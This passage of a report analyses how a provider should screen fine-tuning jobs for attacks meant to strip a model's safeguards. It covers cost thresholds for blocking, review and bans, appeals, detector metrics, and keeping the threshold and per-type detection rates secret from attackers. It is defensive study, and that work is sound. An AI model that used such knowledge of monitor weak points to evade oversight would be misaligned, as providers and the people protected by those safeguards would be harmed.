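This result is much better than that of Rao and Callison-Burch's two-stage systems, in which the second judge mostly repeated the first one's mistakes. A recheck may work less well on fine-tuning jobs, because a strong model can probably confirm hidden instructions in a contract more easily than the purpose of an unusual training set.

### Rare but catastrophic misuse

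L, the loss that the block prevents, is much harder to estimate than C and may be much smaller than the harm the attacker wants to do. OpenAI disabled the accounts of Russian-speaking users who were developing malware and found no evidence that its models had given them abilities they couldn't have got from public sources. For attackers like these, L may be close to zero. But OpenAI's models had refused their direct requests for exploits, and a successful attack job would remove those refusals.

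The losses can also be very large, even for the provider alone. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US government, citing security concerns, imposed export controls on Anthropic's most powerful model, Fable 5, and that Anthropic did not restore global access until two weeks later. Those controls applied to a whole model, not a fine-tuning job, but a provider could fear a similar response if someone did serious damage with a model the provider had fine-tuned.

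Suppose an ordinary successful attack causes $5,000 of harm, and a few contribute to a catastrophe costing $1 billion. These figures and the probabilities in the table are invented. The table shows how the best of the four policies changes when C is $500.

| Chance that an attack leads to catastrophe | Expected loss, L | L as a multiple of C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $6,000 | 12 | Block nothing |
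| 1 in 100,000 | $15,000 | 30 | Block at 1% false positives |
| 1 in 10,000 | $105,000 | 210 | Block at 1% false positives |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,005,000 | 2,010 | Block at 5% false positives |
| 1 in 100 | $10,005,000 | 20,010 | Block every job |

In every row but the first, the catastrophe accounts for most of L. Probably none of the attacks a provider has seen was catastrophic, so they are a poor guide to where to set the threshold. The studies above provide no evidence for choosing between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, although that choice determines whether blocking flagged jobs is worthwhile at all.

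Uncertainty about prevalence makes this worse. When attacks are rare, the decision depends on prevalence multiplied by L, so a tenfold error in either has the same effect, and tenfold errors in both in the same direction make the product wrong by a factor of a hundred.

The last two rows are also less drastic in practice, because a provider has better options than blocking thousands more benign jobs. Suppose it reviewed all 100,000 jobs at $60 each, with the same accuracy as the review described earlier, which confirmed 90% of attacks and mistook 5% of benign jobs for attacks. That would beat blocking at the stricter threshold if L exceeded about $237,000, but it would take more than 700 full-time reviewers. A provider that believed L was in the millions might prefer to offer fine-tuning only on weaker models or to customers it had vetted.

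Someone still has to choose a value for L. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) studies filters that keep planted documents out of the material an AI system retrieves, and treats the cost ratio as a governance decision that technical tests can't settle. It uses ratios of 1, 5, 10 and 20 as illustrations, and only 20 would justify blocking jobs based on the example provider's flags. If a provider counts only its own losses, it will set L too low, because the victims of misuse bear most of the harm.

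### Responses other than blocking

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* gives a separate price to a third option, sending a case for review. Without that price, a system that minimised costs would send everything. The same reasoning extends to other responses. A response that costs a benign customer or the provider an amount *c*, and prevents a share *s* of the loss from an attack, beats doing nothing when:

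*p* × *s* × L > (1 − *p*) × *c*

The next table applies this with L set to $10,000. The costs and shares are rough guesses, which a provider could replace with its own. The threshold for human review also accounts for the $60 of staff time that each attack job takes.

| Response | Cost for a benign job | Share of loss prevented | Worth doing if the probability of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
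| Log the job and watch how the customer uses the model | $1 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Delay release by a day | $20 | 2% | 9.1% |
| Ask the customer for information | $30 | 30% | 1.0% |
| Human review | $85 ($60 of staff time and a 5% chance of a $500 block) | 90% | 0.9% |
| Block the job | $500 | 100% | 4.8% |
| Ban the customer | $5,000 | 200% (this attack and one later one) | 20% |

A flagged job has a 5.3% probability of being an attack, which is high enough for four of the six responses to beat doing nothing. Reviewing flagged jobs is far better than blocking them all. The example provider would gain about $62,000 a month, after subtracting the cost of false alarms, if it blocked every flagged job. It would gain about $418,000 by reviewing them first and blocking only those that reviewers confirmed as attacks, even though the reviewers would wrongly clear 6 attacks.

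When review is available, the provider should block a job without reviewing it only if the probability of attack exceeds about 28%. That threshold falls as L rises. For an ordinary flag, immediate blocking is better than review when L exceeds about $73,000, because the attacks that reviewers wrongly clear then cost more than the mistaken blocks that review prevents.

Delay performs poorly because waiting achieves little by itself, but it makes sense while a review is under way or the customer is answering a question.

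The 4,000 extra jobs flagged at the looser threshold each have about a 0.1% chance of being an attack, which on these assumptions is too low to justify even logging them. The provider might log every job anyway, but the agent's score is no reason to treat these jobs differently.

Asking the customer for information suits cases that the data alone can't settle. OpenAI says a meaningful share of the threat activity it sees, such as translation, code changes and building a website, could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Another kind of request is an identity check, which Anthropic may require before customers use certain capabilities, according to a copy of its help page in *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. The check takes an honest customer little time and makes it harder for a banned one to return, but it doesn't show what a dataset is for.

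What the provider knows about the customer can also change the response. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* multiplies the odds that a document is malicious by 0.25 to 20, depending on how much the system trusts the source. With the same range, a flagged job would have a 1.4% probability of being an attack if it came from a well-established customer and 53% if it came from a highly suspect one. The provider would send the first job to review and could block the second at once. It would have to base such multipliers on evidence, since guesses would put new customers at an unfair disadvantage.

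Banning needs the strongest evidence. On the table's figures, banning a customer is better than just blocking the job only if the probability of attack exceeds 31%. Once reviewers have confirmed a flag, the probability is about 50%, which is above that threshold, but a provider that banned on that basis would still ban about one benign customer for every attacker. Anthropic lists warning, suspension and termination as three levels of action against users who break its rules.

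### Appeals

An appeal gives a benign customer a way to undo a mistake and gives the provider evidence that the detector lacked. It also lets the provider review fewer cases, because only some customers appeal. But the mistake has already harmed the customer by the time anyone looks at it.

From July to December 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. Appeals equaled about 3.6% of bans, and about 3.3% of appeals succeeded. The 1,700 reversals are 0.12% of all bans, but the share of bans that were wrong may differ because most users never appealed. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appeals succeeded, about 47,000 of all bans would have been mistaken. The real number could be lower, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, or higher if reviewers turned down valid appeals.

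These bans covered all kinds of violations, and most of the users probably had less at stake than a company with a fine-tuned model. Still, if the example provider banned every flagged customer and only 3.6% of the 999 benign ones appealed, it would review about 36 of their bans each month. A provider whose flags are mostly wrong can't rely on appeals to correct its mistakes.

A successful appeal can also be slow. In October 2026 OpenAI banned a security researcher for "cyber abuse" after he used its models to study the code of his own television, according to the Chinese news report *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (凤凰网, 2026). OpenAI restored the account, which held about $500 of credit, after 11 days and apologised for deactivating it by mistake.

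Other users say OpenAI rejected their appeals without a proper review. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter says they lost their account after pasting in the CVs of candidates for security-testing jobs, then got a form letter ruling out any further appeal. Only the recruiter's side is public. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a user quotes OpenAI's support staff as saying they could not reopen a final decision, even one made before OpenAI had introduced a broader fix.

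That rule does harm when a detector's errors share a cause. If an update stops the detector from mistaking protein data for false medical information, every earlier block of that kind becomes doubtful, including those that reviewers upheld. The provider could rerun the corrected detector on those jobs, at about $1 each for a simple audit, and contact the customers itself.

A provider can also reduce the harm of a mistaken ban while the appeal is pending. Anthropic lets users of its consumer plans log in and export their data after a ban for breaking its usage policy. A fine-tuning provider might similarly keep a customer's existing models running and suspend only new jobs, unless it has reason to think one of those models is dangerous.

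## How to report results to people who must decide

The people who set a threshold, hire reviewers or regulate a provider usually see a few summary figures rather than individual audits. Some popular figures can make a useless detector look good or rank two detectors in the wrong order. In experiments, most doctors and executives drew the wrong conclusion even from accurate percentages.

### Accuracy, AUROC and F1

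Suppose a vendor tells the example provider that a detector is 99% accurate. With 100,000 jobs a month, that means 1,000 mistakes. The detector could catch all 100 attacks and raise 1,000 false alarms, or miss all 100 and raise 900. Either way, it would be less accurate than flagging nothing, which would be 99.9% accurate.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Von Felten and colleagues trained a model to tell dengue fever from influenza and the common cold, using data in which about 90% of the patients had dengue. The model was 95.0% accurate on that data but 73.2% on a test set with roughly equal numbers of each disease. A model that always answered "dengue" would have scored about 90% on the first set and 33% on the second. A model trained on balanced data scored about 82% on both its training data and the test set.

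The AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks attacks above benign jobs, doesn't depend on the proportion of jobs that are attacks, but it can still put detectors in the wrong order. Reading the training data alone gives a higher AUROC than using Egler and colleagues' full set of tools, but catches less than half as many attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Removing only the agent's ability to run code leaves its AUROC at 0.811, but reduces the share of attacks it catches at that false positive rate from 56.2% to 4.2%.

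But sensitivity at a single false positive rate isn't a safe replacement, because a few benign audits can change it a lot. The agent had its highest AUROC (0.865) when its tools were the training data, questions to both models and the adapted test of harmful questions. With these tools, it caught 47.7% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. With no false alarms, it caught 45.3%, compared with 6.2% for the full set of tools. A cautious buyer could reasonably prefer the smaller set. A report should therefore give sensitivity at two or three false positive rates.

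The F1 score combines PPV, or precision, with sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends on prevalence because precision does. On the balanced data of *PreAct-Bench*, Gemma3-27B has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4, at 0.839 against 0.815. At the benchmark's stated prevalence of 8%, Gemma's precision is 34.9% and GPT-5.4's is 100%. GPT-5.4's figure is 100% because it raised no false alarms in the test, but it could still raise some in use. GPT-5.4 also missed 30.8% of the unethical cases, while Gemma missed only 13.9%. The better choice therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which F1 doesn't account for because it gives precision and recall equal weight.

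### Precision–recall curves

A precision–recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, with one point for each threshold. Researchers often prefer it to the ROC curve when what they are looking for is rare. A thousand false alarms among 100,000 benign jobs move the ROC curve by only one percentage point of false positive rate, but they can greatly reduce precision. The precision–recall curve shows this effect only if the test set has a realistic share of attacks, as the auditing agent's results illustrate.

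| Rule | Sensitivity | Precision on the test set | Precision at 1 in 100 | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag at a 1% false positive rate | 56% | 99% | 36% | 5.3% |
| Flag at a 5% false positive rate | 60% | 95% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Flag every job | 100% | 62% | 1% | 0.1% |

On the test set, the precision–recall curve stays near the top until sensitivity reaches 60%. If only 1 in 1,000 jobs is an attack, it stays near the bottom throughout. Even flagging every job gives a precision of 62% on the test set, because 62% of the audits were of attacks. The area under the curve therefore can't be compared between two studies unless they had the same proportion of attacks. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives a similar example for AI-written essays. A detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 95% has a precision of 16% if 1% of essays are AI-written and 95% if half are.

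A reader who knows the mix can convert a published precision to another prevalence:

odds of a correct flag in use = odds of a correct flag in the test × (prior odds in use / prior odds in the test)

In the auditing agent's test, the odds that a flagged job was an attack were 90 to 1, and the prior odds were 1.6 to 1. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the odds for a flagged job fall to 90 × (1/999) / 1.6, or about 0.056 to 1, which is a probability of 5.3%.

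A low PPV can come from a weak detector, a rare target or both, so reporting the likelihood ratio next to it helps readers tell these apart. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* (2025) gives the PPV of three tools for spotting AI-generated laboratory images at prevalences from 0 to 50%. If 1 image in 200 is fake, the PPVs are 1.04%, 0.75% and 0.61%. Rarity only partly explains these figures, because the tools are also weak, with likelihood ratios of about 2.1, 1.5 and 1.2. At the same prevalence, the auditing agent's PPV would be 22%.

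### How people read test results

*Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with numbers close to the example provider's. Physicians estimated the chance of colon cancer after a positive screening test. The prevalence was 0.3%, the sensitivity 50% and the false positive rate 3%, so the correct answer was about 5%. Of the 24 physicians given these percentages, one came close to the correct answer, and the group's estimates ranged from 1% to 99%. Another 24 received the same information as whole-number counts, and 16 of them found the answer.

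These counts are called natural frequencies. For the example provider, 100 of 100,000 jobs are attacks, and the detector flags 56 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 benign jobs. The counts include the prevalence because they all come from the same 100,000 jobs. "It flags 56 in 100 attacks and 1 in 100 benign jobs" also uses whole numbers but leaves out the prevalence.

Counts also help with harder problems, such as combining a detector with a review. Hoffrage and colleagues gave medical students four kinds of complex problem, including some with two or three tests, and found that counts raised the share of correct answers by an average of 37 percentage points. After brief training on problems with one test, 81% of answers to problems with two tests were correct.

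An often-quoted result about gynaecologists is weaker evidence for presenting results as counts than it seems, because training also contributed to it. Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, asked 160 gynaecologists for the PPV of a mammogram. It was about 9%, but 60% of them put it at 80% to 90%. After a training session in which they learned to turn percentages into counts, 87% could work it out.

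Across many experiments the benefit is smaller. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, cite a meta-analysis in which about 4% of answers were correct with percentages and 24% with counts. According to Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, people still fail with counts partly because many convert them back into probabilities. A provider should therefore do the calculation for its readers and print the result, "56 of 1,055 flagged jobs are attacks", with the counts behind it.

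Business readers may gain less from counts than doctors do. Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet (2015), in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, gave 440 business students and executives problems about matters such as defective supplies and tax audits. Counts raised the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 38.8% overall. Among executives alone, it rose from 26.6% to 36.2%, which could be chance. Of the students asked, 69% had heard of Bayes' rule and 12% could write it down, but neither group did detectably better on the problems.

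Layout also matters. Fenwick and colleagues report that visual aids reliably improve performance because they show which group each number belongs to. Gigerenzer considers tree diagrams of counts ideal for some people, but thinks grids of icons representing individuals are better for others.

Asking readers whether they find a report useful won't reveal whether they understood it. *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* (2023) compared test results presented as percentages and as counts. Almost nobody interpreted the percentages correctly, and almost 30% interpreted the counts correctly, but people rated the two formats as equally useful. A provider could instead ask a few managers how many of the next 100 flagged jobs they expect to be attacks.

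There is less evidence on whether to stress a detector's errors or its successes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had 175 students classify tissue samples with advice from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one kind of sample. They told some students that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. On the samples where the advice was wrong, students made errors 13% of the time if told the error rate, 20% if told the success rate, and 29% if given no figure. The only significant difference was between students told the error rate and those given no figure, and it appeared in only one of three blocks of trials. This supports giving an error rate, but it doesn't show that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct".

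In another of their experiments, people who got a warning along with the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked without the AI. Telling reviewers that most flags are false may therefore not stop them from following the false ones.

Advice can also distort people's sense of what is common. Von Felten and colleagues told 46 people that dengue was very rare in Europe, then had each of them diagnose 120 fictional patients. Advice from an AI trained mostly on dengue cases doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold, compared with advice from an AI trained on balanced data. Over time they chose dengue more often even before seeing the advice. These were laypeople, and both AIs were wrong half the time, so trained reviewers might do better. But a reviewer who spends every day on flagged jobs could also come to overestimate how common attacks are, and a reminder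 of the counts beside each case would be easy to add.

### What to put in a report

Medicine has a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, called STARD, with a 2015 revision and a later extension for AI. A shorter list would do for a fine-tuning screen. At a minimum, a report should give:

- the definition of an attack, including whether accidental damage counts
- how many distinct attack jobs and benign jobs the test used, as well as how many audits
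- the threshold, and whether the developers fixed it before the test
- sensitivity for each type of attack
- the false positive rate, with an interval that allows for repeated audits of the same job
- PPV at several prevalences
- the number of flags a month and the hours needed to review them
- the cost of audits, reviews and mistaken blocks
- the date of the last re-test

Egler and colleagues' threshold shows why the third item matters. They report results at a score of 9 because that score gave a 1% false positive rate in the same audits they used to measure sensitivity. This is normal for an experiment, but a provider should choose the threshold on one set of jobs and measure the error rates on another. It should then report the rates at that threshold, even if a different one looks better.

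Decision-makers can use PPV more easily when it is reported for named settings than for a range of abstract percentages. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025) gives the PPV of AI tools that detect bleeding in the skull as 50% to 61% among unselected emergency patients, and reports it separately for high-risk groups in which more than a third of patients have a bleed. A fine-tuning provider could report separate PPVs for new and long-standing customers if it had some evidence of how the prevalence of attacks differs between them.

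The report should also state how well reviewers agree with each other. When attacks are rare, a count of the cases on which two reviewers disagreed is easier to interpret than Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (2025), a study protocol for prostate biopsies, notes that kappa changes with prevalence, just as PPV does.

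Risk scores need a label saying what they measure. Schnell points out that a "98% AI-generated" verdict may be a transformed model score, a percentile or the share of sentences that look AI-written, and that most readers will take it for a probability. A manager could similarly read a risk score of 9 out of 10 as a 90% chance of an attack, when the chance for the example provider is about 5%.

### A one-page report for the example provider

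The report below uses the figures from the published experiment and the earlier assumptions about reviewers and costs. It starts with a tree of counts so readers can see which group each number belongs to.

- 100,000 jobs arrive in a month.
  - 100 are attacks. (This is an assumption. Nobody has measured it.)
    - The detector flags 56.
    - The detector misses 44.
  - 99,900 are benign.
    - The detector flags 999.
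    - The detector passes 98,901.

Of the 1,055 flagged jobs, 56 are attacks and 999 are false alarms.

| Line | Entry | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an attack | A job that someone submits in order to remove or bypass safeguards. Accidental damage doesn't count. | Regulator |
| Test set | 8 attack jobs and 5 benign jobs, with 20 audits of each | Regulator, safety lead |
| Threshold | Fixed after the test, not before. The exact score is in the restricted annex. | Regulator, safety lead |
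| Attacks caught in the test | 90 of 160 audits. The range is 48 to 64 in 100 for these attacks and wider for new ones. Rates by type are in the restricted annex. | Safety lead |
| False alarms in the test | 1 of 100 audits. In a month of real jobs, this could mean 25 false alarms or 5,400, and having only 5 benign jobs widens the range further. | All three |
| Correct flags if attacks are more or less common | 562 of 1,552 if there are 1,000 attacks a month; 6 of 1,006 if there are 10 | All three |
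| Workload | 1,055 reviews of an hour each, which takes 8 full-time reviewers. At the top of the range for false alarms, it would take 39. | Product manager |
| After review | The provider blocks 101 jobs, of which 51 are attacks and 50 are mistakes. 49 attacks get through. Nobody has yet measured reviewers' accuracy on flagged jobs. | Product manager, safety lead |
| Monthly cost | $63,000 for reviewers' time, $25,000 for mistaken blocks, and more than $100,000 for audits | Product manager |
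| Last re-test | None since the original test in 2025 | Safety lead, regulator |

The product manager must decide how many reviewers to hire and whether blocking 50 legitimate customers a month is acceptable. The most important figure for that decision is the range of 8 to 39 reviewers. A trial run on real jobs would narrow that range, so the manager may want to pay for one before hiring anyone.

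The main figure for the safety lead is the 49 attacks that get through, because no amount of extra reviewing would bring it below 44. The missing re-test also matters, because a figure from 2025 may not describe the attacks that arrive now. The safety lead needs the annex to see which type of attack to test first.

PPV is a poor way for a regulator to compare providers. Two providers could use the same detector and report PPVs of 36% and 5.3% only because one of them attracts ten times as many attacks. The regulator would learn more by having both providers run their detectors on the same test jobs and comparing sensitivity and false positive rates. It also needs each provider's definition of a correct flag, since a provider that counts every unsafe model as a correct flag can report a much higher PPV without changing anything else.

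### What to publish and what to show an auditor

Publishing all of this could help attackers. The two riskiest lines are the exact threshold, which shows how suspicious a job can look before anyone examines it, and sensitivity by type, which shows which attacks the detector handles worst. The model report therefore moves both to an annex. A provider that uses a public detector has more reason for caution. Egler and colleagues have published their agent's instructions and scoring guide and released its code, so if a provider uses it, the threshold and any changes the provider has made may be the only parts an attacker doesn't know.

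Most other lines are of little use to an attacker. Knowing that the provider employs 8 reviewers or tested only 5 benign jobs doesn't help anyone design a better attack. Whether to publish overall sensitivity is harder to decide. A figure of 56% might encourage an attacker with many accounts and deter one who can't risk losing an account, but if the provider withholds it, customers and the public can't judge whether the screen works.

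*PreAct-Bench* acknowledges in its ethics statement that its examples of hidden wrongdoing could help someone build a deceptive agent, but justifies publishing them partly because they are synthetic, abstract and free of working instructions. That justification doesn't cover a provider's test attacks, which must work to be useful for measuring sensitivity. The provider can publish how many attacks it used and keep the data private.

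If the threshold is secret, outsiders can't check that it was fixed in advance. The provider can solve this by giving the threshold and the test plan to an independent auditor before the test begins. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that anyone can recompute from the file and that changes if the file does. The file should include some random text, since an attacker could otherwise find the threshold by trying all eleven possible scores.

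The auditor would need the exact threshold, the score from every audit, the rates by type, the reviewers' results on known test cases, and supervised access to the test jobs. With the individual scores, the auditor can recalculate the results at other thresholds and see how much the results depend on one or two benign jobs.

The public could then see the auditor's conclusions without the details behind them. The auditor might confirm that the provider fixed the threshold beforehand, that it re-tested the detector within the past three months, and that the detector caught at least 30 in 100 attacks of each type in the test. The last statement would give the public a minimum detection rate without revealing which type of attack the detector misses most often.
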